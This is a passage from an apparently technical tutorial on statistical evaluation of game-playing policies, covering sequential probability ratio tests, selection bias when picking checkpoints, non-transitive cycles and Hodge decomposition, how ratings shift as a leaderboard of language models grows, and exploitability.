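The upper limit of 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, or 19. Each sequence of results that ends at this limit is about 19 times as probable under H1 as under H0. Together, these sequences have a probability of about 95% under H1, so they have a probability of about 5% under H0. This 5% error rate accounts for every point at which the test could stop, whereas checking a 95% interval repeatedly gives a higher error rate. If the policy wins 55% of its games, the test takes about 530 games on average, compared with about 1,080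 for a fixed-length match with the same error rates.

Fishtest uses a generalized version. Two hypotheses about the average score don't determine the probabilities of all five pair totals, so the program fills in the missing ones with the values that best fit the results so far. It also expresses the hypotheses in normalized Elo, which divides the lead by the noise:

normalized Elo = 347.4 × (score − ½) / σ

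Here σ is the standard deviation per game, calculated from the pairs, so σ² is half the variance of a pair's total score. In a game without draws between equal, independent policies, σ is ½ and normalized Elo is the same as ordinary Elo. In the test of 78,172 games, σ was 0.21, so a lead of 1.4 ordinary Elo points equaled 3.3 normalized points.

For small leads, the LLR after n games is close to

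n × (e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>0</sub>) × (2e − e<sub>0</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>) / 241,400

where e is the measured lead and e<sub>0</sub> and e<sub>1</sub> are the leads under the two hypotheses, all in normalized Elo. With e = 3.28, e<sub>0</sub> = 0 and e<sub>1</sub> = 2 this gives 2.95, the value at which Fishtest stopped the test and passed the change. The formula contains neither the draw rate nor the openings, which explains the choice of scale. With ordinary Elo, the same two hypotheses would take far longer to separate in a noisy game than in a quiet one.

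The LLR moves like a random walk with a drift, so one can calculate how long a test will last. With hypotheses of 0 and 2 normalized Elo:

| True lead, normalized Elo | Chance of passing | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | 88,000 |
| 0 | 5% | 160,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 262,000 |
| 2 | 95% | 160,000 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 44,000 |

A fixed-length match would need about 327,000 games for the same error rates. The sequential test saves the most games when the change is clearly good or clearly bad, and the fewest when the true difference in strength is halfway between the hypotheses. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251221-1443* (2025), a change worth about 0.9 ordinary Elo points took 263,190 games to pass its second test.

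Changes to Stockfish normally have to pass two tests, first in fast games and then in slower ones with stricter hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5. A change with no effect on playing strength at either speed would pass both about once in 1,700 attempts. However, a change's effect can depend on the speed of the games. One change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) failed in fast games after 108,320 games, with an estimated difference of −0.3 Elo points. It then passed three tests with longer thinking times, where the estimates were 2.6, 4.0 and 7.2. The estimates rise steadily with thinking time, a pattern luck rarely produces, so repeated attempts are an unlikely explanation for the three passes.

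Doubling the gap between the hypotheses cuts the number of games needed to a quarter. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends hypotheses of 0 and 2 Elo for Stockfish's fast games, 0 and 5 for other strong engines, and 0 and 10 for weaker ones, whose improvements tend to be larger. To check that a simplification does no harm, testers shift the hypotheses down, for instance to −5 and 0.

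An SPRT with hypotheses meant for tiny gains can remain undecided even when the gap is huge. In the forum post *sprt and margin of error* (Kaufman), a chess programmer complained that a test was still undecided after 148 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, a lead of about 160 Elo points. With hypotheses of 0 and 2 Elo, the LLR after this result would be at most about 1. The SPRT measures which hypothesis fits the results better, and a 160-point lead fits both very poorly. The evaluator should either set the hypotheses further apart or, for a quick check of an obvious difference, play a match of fixed length.

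A sequential test is suited to a yes-or-no decision but is a poor way to measure a lead. With hypotheses of 0 and 2 normalized Elo points, the LLR can be positive only when the measured lead is above 1, so every change that passes shows a lead of more than 1 point, even if it is worthless and passed by luck. The developers of Stockfish warn that the estimates are unbiased only if failed changes are included. They therefore expect the gains from individual tests to add up to more than the gain that a later fixed-length match measures for all the changes together.

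### Picking the best of many

The same bias affects anyone who trains a policy and keeps the best checkpoint. Suppose ten equally strong checkpoints each play 100 games against the same fixed opponent of equal strength. Each measured rating has a standard error of 35 Elo points. The highest of ten independent measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rating, so the winner looks about 53 points stronger than it is. Its measured win rate will be around 58%, and someone who sees only its 100 games can't tell that it was chosen from ten checkpoints.

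| Equal checkpoints | Winner's excess after 100 games each | After 1,000 games each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 Elo | 6 Elo |
| 10 | 53 Elo | 17 Elo |
| 50 | 78 Elo | 25 Elo |

Real checkpoints differ in strength, so the winner's lead comes partly from strength and partly from luck. If the checkpoints' true ratings have a standard deviation of 35 points, the same as the measurement error, the winner will appear about 76 points above the average checkpoint, and only half of that lead is real. Choosing the winner is still the best use of the data, but publishing the rating used to select it is a mistake because that rating overstates its strength.

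To avoid the bias from picking a winner, the evaluator chooses the best checkpoint from the first set of games, then plays new games with it and reports only those. Adding the old games to the new ones brings back part of the bias. With 100 old and 100 new games, the winner among ten equal checkpoints would still look 27 Elo points too strong on average. Most of the budget can go into the second match, since the first is only needed to find a good candidate. A second match of 400 games gives a margin of ±34 points, or less if there are draws.

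New games should also use new starting conditions. Stockfish's developers have noticed that changes which pass their tests are partly selected for suiting the opening book used, and can do worse with another book. The current version has been through years of this selection, so they don't compare books by playing it against an older version. Instead they play the current version against itself for about 60,000 games, giving one side 30% more thinking time, and prefer the book that gives that side the larger lead in normalized Elo. By this test, books of uneven openings are better than balanced ones.

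## Transitivity, additivity and cycles

More games shrink the margin of error of a win rate, but they can't correct predictions from a model that doesn't fit the pool. A single rating per policy rests on two assumptions that are easy to confuse, transitivity and additivity. A pool is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Additivity is the assumption from the scheduling section that log-odds add up along a chain of policies. It is much stronger than transitivity, and the Elo formula requires it.

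### What each assumption demands

Suppose A beats B in 64% of games and B beats C in 76%, which correspond to leads of 100 and 200 Elo points. The assumptions differ in what they require of A's win rate against C:

| Assumption | A's win rate against C |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | more than 50% |
| Strong transitivity | at least 76% |
| Additivity | 85%, a lead of 300 points |

An additive pool is always transitive. If A beats B and B beats C in more than half their games, both log-odds are positive. A's log-odds against C are their sum, so A must also beat C. But a pool can be transitive without being additive. If A beat C in only 51% of games, the pool would still be transitive, even though no three ratings could reproduce all three win rates.

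Strong transitivity, or strong stochastic transitivity in statistics, lies between transitivity and additivity. It means the stronger of two policies does at least as well as the weaker one against every opponent. In a balanced round robin, the stronger policy then scores more points in total. Elo ratings fitted to those results follow the order of the totals, so they rank the pool correctly even if it isn't additive. The misranking in the five-player pool of Tang and colleagues could therefore only happen with an uneven schedule.

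Hamilton and colleagues give a simple example of a pool that is strongly transitive but not additive. Three players may choose only rock or scissors, and a coin flip settles draws. They choose rock 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Rock beats scissors, so the player who picks it more often wins more often. The 90% player beats the 50% player in 70% of games, the 50% player beats the 10% player in 70%, and the 90% player beats the 10% player in 90%. Additivity would require 84% for the last pair. A single number per player, the share of rock, determines every win rate, but the Elo formula uses the wrong curve to turn that number into win rates.

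### Three policies in a circle

Suppose three policies behave like rock, paper and scissors. R beats S in 80% of games, S beats P in 80%, and P beats R in 80%. If each pair plays 100 games, each policy wins 80 games against one opponent and 20 against the other, for a total of 100 out of 200.

Equal totals give equal ratings, so the fit predicts 50% for every pairing and is wrong by 30 percentage points each time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) concludes that Elo has no predictive power in such a game. Predictions from the true win rates would have an average log loss of 0.500 here. Predictions from the ratings have a log loss of 0.693, the same as predicting 50% without any data.

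The equal ratings correctly describe how many points each policy scores in a round robin, but they don't help predict who will win a particular match. If the evaluator skipped the games between P and R, the ratings would be misleading. R would lead S by 241 points and S would lead P by 241, so R's predicted win rate against P would be 94%, while its actual win rate is 20%.

### A wrong order without a circle

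Elo ratings can also put policies in the wrong order when a correct order exists. In the three-policy pool from the opening section, A beats both of the others, yet B's fitted rating is 77 Elo points higher than A's.

This happens because the fit matches only each policy's total points, and many different matrices have the same totals. To get from one to another in a pool of three, shift some percentage points around the circle. Adding 16 points to B's win rate against A, to A's against C, and to C's against B changes no total, because each policy gains 16 points against one opponent and loses 16 against the other:

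| Pairing | Actual | Shifted by 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 45% | 61% |
| A against C | 55% | 71% |
| C against B | 5% | 21% |

The shifted column contains exactly the win rates the fit predicts. These form the only additive matrix with these totals. A pool in which A beats B 60–40, A and C tie, and B beats C 100–0 would get the same three ratings.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel built a family of such pools with three players. The first player beats each of the others with probability γ, and the second beats the third with probability δ. When γ and δ are both above one half, the pool is transitive but not additive. Additivity would require the second and third players to be equally strong, because the first does equally well against both, but the second beats the third more often than not.

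Over one game per pair, the best player's expected score is 2γ and the second player's is 1 − γ + δ. The ratings therefore wrongly place the second player above the best player whenever δ > 3γ − 1.

| The best player beats both others in | The second player is rated first if it beats the third in more than |
|---|---|
| 51% of games | 53% |
| 55% | 65% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 65% | 95% |
| 67% or more | never |

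So B doesn't need a 95% win rate against C to overtake A. Anything above 65% is enough.

A balanced round robin can put a transitive pool in the wrong order when some wins are much wider than others. The margin of a pairing is the winner's win rate minus 50%. Suppose A is just above B in the true order. In the games between them, A's win rate exceeds B's by at least twice the smallest margin. Against each of the other n − 2 policies, B's win rate can exceed A's by at most the largest margin minus the smallest. A balanced round robin therefore always gives the right order if the pool is transitive and the largest margin is less than n/(n − 2) times the smallest.

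Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, derive the same limit for fitted ratings when all the margins are small. The largest margin may be at most 3 times the smallest for three policies, 1.25 times for ten and 1.04 times for 50, so hardly any large tournament satisfies the limit. In the example, the largest margin is nine times the smallest. A pool that exceeds the limit may still be ranked correctly, but this is not guaranteed. Vadori and Savani propose compressing the win rates before the fit until the margins are nearly equal. At the extreme, this amounts to counting matches won instead of games won.

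### Comparing predictions with results

The most direct check is to set the predicted win rates beside the observed ones. Balduzzi and colleagues did this for eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. The typical error per entry was about 11 percentage points. Three of the programs formed a cycle, which the ratings turned into a ranking:

| Pairing | Observed | Predicted by Elo |
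|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% |

The value network estimates who is winning, and the policy network proposes moves. The ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

Luck also causes differences between predicted and observed win rates, so an evaluator should compare each difference with its standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/N) for a predicted win rate p and N games. The evaluator can then divide each difference by its standard error, square the result, and add up the squares over all pairs. If the model is correct and every pair has played many games, the sum averages (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 for n policies. This is the number of independent ways the matrix can depart from additivity, which is one for three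 policies and 1,176 for 50.

In the three-policy pool, with 100 games per pair, the differences of 16 percentage points are 3.3, 3.5 and 3.9 standard errors. Their squares sum to 38, whereas chance alone would push the sum above 3.84 only 5% of the time. With ten games per pair, the same percentages would give a sum of 3.8, so the problem could easily go undetected in a short tournament.

This check requires a fairly complete matrix. In records of human games, most pairs have never met, so Tang and colleagues used the test described earlier, which checks whether information from half of the games improves a fit on the other half. That information was the two players' ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between the ratings matters, and the second fit already estimates it. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood and should average about 2 if the model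 holds. It was 37 for tennis, 2,020 for chess and 193,411 for Go. Since the chess and Go datasets have similar numbers of games, the misfit per game was more than 80 times as large in Go.

A large value can also come from people improving or getting worse over time, which violates the model even without cycles. Cycles can exist when the value is small, too. In the 80% rock-paper-scissors pool, all three policies would get nearly the same rating from the first half of the games, so adding those ratings to the second fit wouldn't reveal the cycle.

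### Counting circular trios

If every pair in a pool has been compared and no pair is tied, any cycle contains a cycle of three, so evaluators usually count those. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* and *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), both count cycles of three. Xiangqi players' results also contained such cycles.

*JiangJun* counts circular trios by building a matrix with a 1 wherever the row policy beats the column policy and a 0 elsewhere, then cubing it. Each diagonal entry of the result is the number of circular trios that include the corresponding policy. The diagonal sum counts every trio three times, once for each member, so dividing it by three gives the number of trios.

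Counting the circular trios requires only each policy's number of matches won. In a trio that isn't circular, exactly one member beats the other two. A policy that wins w matches beats both other members in w(w − 1)/2 trios. Adding this up over all policies gives the number of non-circular trios, and the rest are circular.

Noise can also make policies appear to form a cycle. If coin flips decided every match, a quarter of all trios would be cyclic. The rate can be only slightly lower for close matches in an additive pool. For example, if A beats B in 51% of games, B beats C in 51%, and A beats C in 52%, the three will appear to form a cycle in 17% of tournaments with 500 games per pair, and in 6% with 2,000.

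Repeating the count with more games per pair is a good test of whether the circles are real, because false ones disappear. A stricter approach counts a trio only if all three win rates exceed 50% by more than their margins of error.

### Splitting the log-odds into two parts

Counting trios treats a 51% win like a 99% win. The Hodge decomposition, named after a theorem in geometry, uses the sizes of the wins as well. It splits the matrix of log-odds into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic part that they can't:

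1. Replace each win rate p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Multiplying by 174 converts them to Elo points.
2. Average each row, including the zero on the diagonal. The average for row i is the rating r<sub>i</sub>.
3. The rating part of entry i, j is r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>.
4. The cyclic part is whatever remains.

For the three-policy pool, the ratings are 23.2 for A, 158.9 for B and −182.1 for C:

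| Pairing | Lead in Elo points | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 34.9 | −135.6 | 170.5 |
| B over C | 511.5 | 341.0 | 170.5 |
| C over A | −34.9 | −205.4 | 170.5 |

The cyclic part is the same for all three because it is one third of the sum of the leads around the circle, 34.9 + 511.5 − 34.9. In a larger pool, it is the sum around the circle through i, j and k, averaged over every policy k in the pool, including i and j themselves, for which the sum is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can reproduce a matrix exactly if and only if the log-odds around every trio add up to zero. The cyclic part averages zero in each row, so it does not affect the ratings, however large it is.

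The ratings here, which average log-odds, put B 136 points above A, while the Bradley–Terry fit gives 77. The two methods would agree if the pool were additive. The 95% result counts as 512 points, so it has a lot of weight in the average, whereas the fit only has to match the number of games won.

In the 80% rock-paper-scissors pool, every row average is zero, so the rating part is zero and the cyclic part is 241 points for each pairing.

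Hamilton and colleagues summarize the split as a ratio. For each part, they take the square root of the sum of the squared entries on the natural-log scale and add 1. They then divide the cyclic value by the rating value, and call a pool predominantly transitive if the ratio is below 1. The ratio is 4.4 for the rock-paper-scissors pool and 0.77 for the three-policy pool, even though the ratings in the three-policy pool predict the wrong winner for one of the three pairings. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the ratings put the policies in the right order.

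The term "cyclic part" can also mislead, because this part measures every departure from additivity, whether or not there are cycles. In the game with only rock and scissors, its size is 29 Elo points per pairing for the players who choose rock 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, although there is no cycle among them. A related method by Bertrand and colleagues splits the matrix into several components, each either transitive or cyclic. Vadori and Savani found a transitive pool that this method splits into two cyclic components, though they describe such cases as rare.

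Noise inflates the cyclic part more than the rating part. The ratings of n policies have n − 1 degrees of freedom and the full matrix has n(n − 1)/2, so if every entry is equally noisy, a fraction (n − 2)/n of the noise ends up in the cyclic part. With 50 policies that is 96%. The log-odds of an even match have a standard error of about 35 Elo points after 100 games, 16 after 500 and 8 after 2,000, so a cyclic part of ten points in a tournament with 500 games per pair could be chance. In simulations with three players, Hamilton and colleagues needed more than 1,000 games per pair for their measure to stabilize, although a rough indication appeared much earlier. A 100% result, like AlphaGo's against Zen, has infinite log-odds and must first be adjusted with one of the corrections for perfect records.

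### Cycles among the Exploding Kittens agents

Ananda Kumar's card-game tournaments were big enough for most of these checks. Each training recipe's 20 checkpoints played a qualifier with 300 games per pair, and the best ten from each recipe advanced to a 50-agent round robin with 500 games per pair. The top 20 agents then played each other again in a playoff with 2,000 games per pair.

In the round robin, one agent ranked first by games won but eighth by opponents beaten. Its win rate ranged from 76% against its easiest opponent to 37% against its hardest, while the agent that later won the playoff stayed between 49% and 70% against everyone. Ranking by opponents beaten instead of games won moved 23 of the 50 agents by at least two places.

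The training recipe seemed to affect how checkpoints' ranks changed when Ananda Kumar counted opponents beaten. The uneven agent's recipe copied five different algorithms and a rule-based bot before self-play, and its four best checkpoints all fell by five to eight places. The champion's recipe copied six checkpoints of a single algorithm, and its four best all rose by one to three places. He trained each recipe from only one random seed, so the difference could be peculiar to those runs.

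In 26 of the 190 pairings among the top 20 of the round robin, the 95% interval for the lower-rated agent's win rate lay entirely above 50%. If the ratings ordered every pair correctly, luck would produce at most about five such results (2.5% of 190). This is strong evidence that the ratings order some pairs wrongly. It isn't evidence of cycles, because the transitive three-policy pool also has a misordered pair, in which B has the higher rating but A wins.

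The evidence for cycles is weaker. In the same round robin, 15% of the 1,140 trios among the top 20 were circular, or about 170. That count includes narrow wins, and many of these agents were nearly even over their 500 games per pair. The playoff repeated the test with the same 20 agents and four times as many games per pair. They won 19, 18, 17, 15, 15, 13, 10, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 4 and 4 matches. The shortcut gives 1,035 ordered trios, leaving 105 circular ones, or 9%.

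The number of cycles fell by almost two fifths when the results became more precise, so many of the original ones were probably noise. Some of the remaining 105 may be too. With agents this closely matched, even more games would be needed to show which cycles are real.

The playoff's champion beat everyone, the runner-up lost only to the champion, and the third-placed agent lost only to those two, so none of them was in a circular trio. The other 17 agents formed 105 circular trios, 15% of all trios among them.

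### Cycles are widest at middling skill

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues found in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that this shape is common. They sampled about 1,000 agents for each of nine games. For board games, they produced agents from very weak to very strong by varying how many moves ahead a search looked or how many simulations it ran. For StarCraft II, they used agents from AlphaStar's training.

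If height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that level, most games look like a spinning top. Near the bottom, agents are so bad that almost any sensible change produces one that beats them all. Near the top, agents approach perfect play, which nothing beats. Cycles are most common in between, where agents can play in many different styles, each with its own weaknesses. Results between agents far apart in skill are transitive, because the stronger one wins whatever their styles.

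Czarnecki and colleagues also sorted each pool into layers to measure the width. The top layer consists of the policies in a mixture that no policy in the pool beats on average. Removing that layer and repeating the calculation gives the next one. In a transitive pool each layer contains one policy, while rock, paper and scissors share a single layer.

People's games seem to follow the same pattern. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) analyzed more than a billion games from two online chess servers, using both layers and circular trios. Cycles were most common at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where most of the players were, and rarer above and below that range. Sanjaya and colleagues think that cycles make it hard for players to progress beyond it. The larger number of players might also explain part of the peak, if more players means more styles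 to sample.

Games differ in how transitive their results are. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million chess games between strong online players and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. Among pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the main component of the results was fully transitive. The StarCraft results remained less transitive even with more than 200 games per pair. Some games don't fit the spinning-top pattern at all. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and every division loses to some other one, so cycles persist however well the players play.

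Cycles therefore affect a ranking more when the policies are close in strength. Suppose the cyclic part can shift the lead between two policies by up to 50 Elo points in either direction. If their ratings are 200 points apart, the stronger policy's real lead is between 150 and 250, so it wins between 70% and 81% of the games. The win rate predicted from the ratings, 76%, may be slightly off, but it favors the right policy. If the ratings are 20 points apart, the real lead is between −30 and 70, so either policy could win more of the games. Ratings are thus most reliable for comparing a new policy with much older checkpoints, and least reliable for choosing among finalists, which earlier rounds have selected to be similar in strength.

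An imperfect rating can predict better than the matrix when games are few. Tang and colleagues compared Elo with a pairwise method, which predicts each game from the pair's own past win rate and can represent any cycle. Elo was better in five of the six datasets on which they ran both. For StarCraft, its average log loss was 0.571, against 0.675 for the pairwise method. The exception was Hearthstone, which had only 27 competitors with about 4,600 games each, and where the pairwise method was slightly better, at 0.685 against 0.690.

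For a pairing near 50%, the observed win rate after N games has an average squared error of about 0.25/N. If the rating's prediction is off by m, its squared error is m², ignoring the smaller sampling error of the ratings themselves. The observed win rate therefore becomes the better predictor after about 0.25/m² games. That is 2,500 games if the prediction is off by one percentage point, 100 if it is off by five, and about ten for the 16-point errors in the three-policy pool.

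## How ratings depend on the opponents

In an additive pool, one set of ratings reproduces the win rate of every pairing, so adding opponents changes existing ratings only by chance. Most real pools are not additive. In these, a policy's rating also depends on which opponents are in the pool, and it can change even when the policy plays exactly as before.

### Adding a copy

In the 80% rock-paper-scissors cycle, all three policies have the same rating. Call them A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Then someone adds a clone of C, which splits its games with the original 50–50 and does exactly as well as C against A and B:

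| | against A | against B | against C | against the clone | total | rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80 | 20 | 20 | 120 of 300 | −53 |
| B | 20 | – | 80 | 80 | 180 of 300 | +53 |
| C | 80 | 20 | – | 50 | 150 of 300 | 0 |
| Clone of C | 80 | 20 | 50 | – | 150 of 300 | 0 |

B now collects its easy points twice, and A faces its worst opponent twice. The fit gives B a 106-point lead over A and predicts that B will win 65% of their games. B still wins 20%, as before. More clones make the error larger:

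| Copies of C in the pool | B's lead over C | Predicted win rate of B against A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 53 | 65% |
| 5 | 129 | 81% |
| 10 | 174 | 88% |
| 100 | 233 | 94% |

With enough copies, B's lead over C approaches 241 points, the correct value for an 80% win rate. The fit is accurate for B against C because those games make up nearly all of B's games, but it is almost completely wrong for A against B.

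Balduzzi and colleagues described this weakness in 2018. In their example, policies form a cycle in which each beats the next 99% of the time. Adding a single copy of one policy and then averaging each policy's log-odds puts one policy 200 Elo points above the copied one and another 200 points below it, although no policy in the cycle is better than the rest. They point out that this inflation causes problems when Elo ratings guide training.

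Population-based training can use ratings in this way. It trains many agents at once and regularly overwrites the weakest with altered copies of the strongest, which fills the pool with near-clones. In the pool of four above, the next step would replace A, the lowest-rated policy, with a copy of B. But A was the only policy that beat B more often than not. The Bs would then win 80% of their games against the Cs, and no remaining opponent would expose their weakness.

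A pool also gains clones whenever an evaluator enters many checkpoints from one training run. Nine of the 20 agents in the Exploding Kittens playoff came from a single recipe, so an agent from any other recipe played nearly half its games against that one family. An agent that happened to do well against the family would have benefited in nine matchups. Ananda Kumar didn't test how the playoff ranking would change with fewer agents from that recipe, so the size of the effect there is unknown. An evaluator can test this without new games by dropping all but one checkpoint of each run, refitting the ratings, and checking which policies move in the ranking.

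### When a leaderboard grows

Game Arena's overall leaderboard grew from 23 language models in its first release to 39 by 11 November 2026. Fifteen of the original entries stayed exactly the same. Plomecka and colleagues compared their ratings before and after, and these are seven of them:

| Unchanged model | With 23 models | With 39 models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 310.6 | 283.6 | −27.0 |
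| Claude Opus 5 | 247.0 | 248.2 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 243.3 | 221.8 | −21.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 219.5 | 208.1 | −11.4 |
| o3 | 151.8 | 164.5 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.9 | 104.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.2 | 81.4 | +19.2 |

GPT-5.5 had led the first release, but its rating fell in the second. Its 95% intervals, 302 to 319 before and 276 to 290 after, don't overlap, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Strong models mostly lost points and weak ones mostly gained them. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 248 points to 202. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level in the first release and 26 points apart in the second.

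Besides the 16 newcomers, eight of the original models re-entered with a new harness, the software that presents the game to a model and reads its moves, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. The 15 unchanged models were therefore in a pool where 24 of the 39 entries were effectively new policies. The mix of close and lopsided games also changed, which by itself can pull a strong model's rating towards the middle. The published figures don't separate the effects of these changes.

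The order of the unchanged models was far more stable than their ratings. Only two of the 105 pairs among them swapped places between the first leaderboard and the second, and no model moved more than one rank within the group. GPT-5.5's rating fell by 27 points, but the model had not got worse.

### Holding the scale still

An anchor fixes the zero of the scale but not the distances between ratings. Plomecka and colleagues held the average rating of the 15 unchanged models constant, but GPT-5.5's rating still fell because the ratings of those 15 models moved closer together.

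The apparent change still depends heavily on the choice of anchor. If the leaderboard had set its weakest model to zero in both releases (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the first, GPT-6 Luna in the second), GPT-5.5 would have dropped from 310.6 to 205.8. If GPT-5.5 had been the anchor, its rating would have stayed at 310.6 and Claude Opus 5 would have appeared to gain 28 points. An average over many unchanged policies is the safest of these options, because no single policy's luck or change of opponents can move the average far.

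Yang and colleagues used a frozen pool of 1,920 human-written opponents with fixed ratings. The AI-written programs in their competition don't play each other, so adding a new one can't change any other program's rating. Programs that different AI systems write months apart remain comparable, provided they face the same opponents under the same rules.

The frozen ratings keep any errors they started with, though. Some of the human entrants had also submitted several related versions of a program, which remain in the pool, and each version counts separately in every new program's total.

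Programs with the same total also get the same rating, even if they beat different opponents. In the mining game MoneCraft, the programs of three AI systems were all rated 2288.2. They may have played similarly, or they may just have had equal totals.

A program can rank first in such a pool without beating the leader. Suppose the pool has one opponent rated 1500 and nine rated 1300, and a new program plays ten games against each. It loses all ten games to the leader but wins 90% of its games against the others. Its rating is about 1575, which puts it first. Yang and colleagues therefore caution that a program ranked first has not necessarily beaten the human leader head-to-head.

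Competitors can also tune their programs to a frozen pool. The AI systems in this competition could run 128 tests against opponents of their choice, study the replays, and request 16 evaluations against the whole pool. The published rating is the highest that a program reached in those evaluations, so it includes some luck and possibly some tricks that work only against the programs in the pool. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't measure play against unseen opponents. Holding back part of the pool until the final evaluation would measure that.

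The simplest way to compare policies is to test them against a single fixed opponent. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) tested agents for five board games against one frozen checkpoint per game from the software library Pgx. Each test used 1,024 games, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. Their training method reached an average win rate of 50% after 75 million simulator steps, while the strongest rival method needed 300 million. These step counts are directly comparable because the opponent in each game never changed.

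Ratings depend on the conditions of play, including how each opponent chooses its moves. The frozen checkpoint sampled its moves from its network's probabilities, while the agents under test always played their top choice. An agent that wins half its games against the checkpoint under these conditions isn't necessarily as strong as the checkpoint would be if it also played its top choice.

A single fixed opponent also measures agents well only if they are near its own strength. Ota and colleagues ran a small Othello tournament, with 100 games per pair, to check their software. An agent from another public project and their own version of AlphaZero, a well-known self-play method, each won 97% of games against a random player, which puts both 604 Elo points above it. But the AlphaZero agent won 87% of the games between the two, a lead of 330 points. The random player was too weak to reveal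 this gap, since each agent lost only three games to it, which leaves each 604-point lead uncertain by roughly 190 points either way.

### Ratings from different papers

Ratings of 1600 in one paper and 1500 in another don't show which policy is stronger, partly because the zero points differ. Ananda Kumar shifts the ratings in each tournament so that they average 1200, which would give the champion of a weak field much the same rating as the champion of a strong one. In Game Arena's tables for single games, the weakest model has a rating of 0.

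Adjusting the zero wouldn't be enough, because the distances between ratings differ too. In Game Arena's chess table, Gemini 4 Carbon is 1,648 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the overall leaderboard, which combines ten games, they are 329 points apart. Distances also depend on the pool, as we saw when it grew from 23 to 39 models, and on choices such as how the evaluator treats draws, perfect records and the advantage of moving first.

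Even two ratings from the same project may not be comparable. Ananda Kumar logged an online Elo rating in every training run but did not use it for any of the results. Each run computed its rating against its own pool of opponents, and the ratings did not match the order of the final tournament.

Comparisons with human chess ratings fail for the same reason. A person rated 1648 is an ordinary club player, but Gemini 4 Carbon's chess rating of 1647.7 can't be used to predict how it would do against that person, because no human played in the pool. If Plomecka and colleagues had set the weakest model's rating to 1000, the same games would have given Gemini 4 Carbon a grandmaster's rating. To put a policy on the human scale, an evaluator has to play it against people with established ratings, or against programs that have played such people, under the same time limits.

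Two pools that share a policy can be joined at that policy, but this assumes that the rating gaps implied by the win rates add up. In the three-policy pool from the earlier sections, joining one paper's games between A and B to another's between B and C would put A 546 points ahead of C, when the real lead is 35. Several shared opponents make the link more reliable, and direct games between the policies avoid the problem.

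### Opponents from outside the pool

Even a large, well-anchored tournament measures only how well policies play against the others in it. In the Exploding Kittens playoff, Ananda Kumar found that the agents' rank against the two language models had a correlation of −0.12 with their rank by matches won and −0.28 with their rank by rating.

With only 20 agents, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for the first runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.3, and the real uncertainty is larger because the agents come from a handful of training runs. All 20 were finalists of similar strength, left after two rounds of selection, and a high rank among them didn't predict good results against outsiders. It probably would across a wider range of skill, from beginners to experts.

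The recipe that did best against outside opponents produced agents that finished near the bottom of the playoff. It required the opponent to be fixed, rather than a saved copy of the learner, in at least 40% of matchmaking decisions.

Ananda Kumar suggests a trade-off. An agent that trains mainly against its own past versions learns to beat strong players that resemble it, while one that keeps meeting different opponents learns to cope with unfamiliar play. The training logs support this only in part:

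| Recipe | Share of fixed opponents late in training | Language models' win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% rule | 58–60% | 7.3% |
| Copied one algorithm (GRPO) | 30–31% | 11.6% |
| Started from random weights | 3% | 12.4% |

The recipe with the most fixed opponents is clearly best. The other two differ tenfold in their share of fixed opponents, yet the language models did about equally well against both (the 0.8 percentage point gap is within the margin of error). If more variety in training steadily improved results against outsiders, the third recipe should have done much worse than the second. The baseline would have been the cleanest comparison, since it differs from the first recipe only in lacking the rule, but Ananda Kumar trained it before adding this log.

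### The worst possible opponent

The language models weren't trying to find the agents' weaknesses. A stricter test uses the opponent that does best against the policy, known as its best response. Let w(π, σ) be the win rate of policy π against opponent σ when both play each side equally often. The exploitability of π is

exploitability(π) = ½ − min<sub>σ</sub> w(π, σ)

where the minimum runs over every possible opponent, including ones that nobody has built. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy that no opponent can beat on average has an exploitability of 0. A policy that loses every game to some opponent has the maximum, 50 percentage points.

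In a small game, the best response can be worked out by hand. Ota and colleagues use one called Count Up, in which two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a total that starts at 0, and whoever brings it to 7 or more wins. A player who leaves the total at 4 wins, because the opponent can reach only 5 or 6. By the same reasoning, leaving it at 1 wins, so the first player can always win by adding 1 on the first turn.

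Consider a policy that plays Count Up perfectly except for one mistake: when the total is 2, it adds 1 instead of 2. Against an opponent that always adds 2, it wins from both sides:

- Moving first, it takes the total to 1. The total then goes to 3, 4, 6 and 7, and the policy makes the last move.
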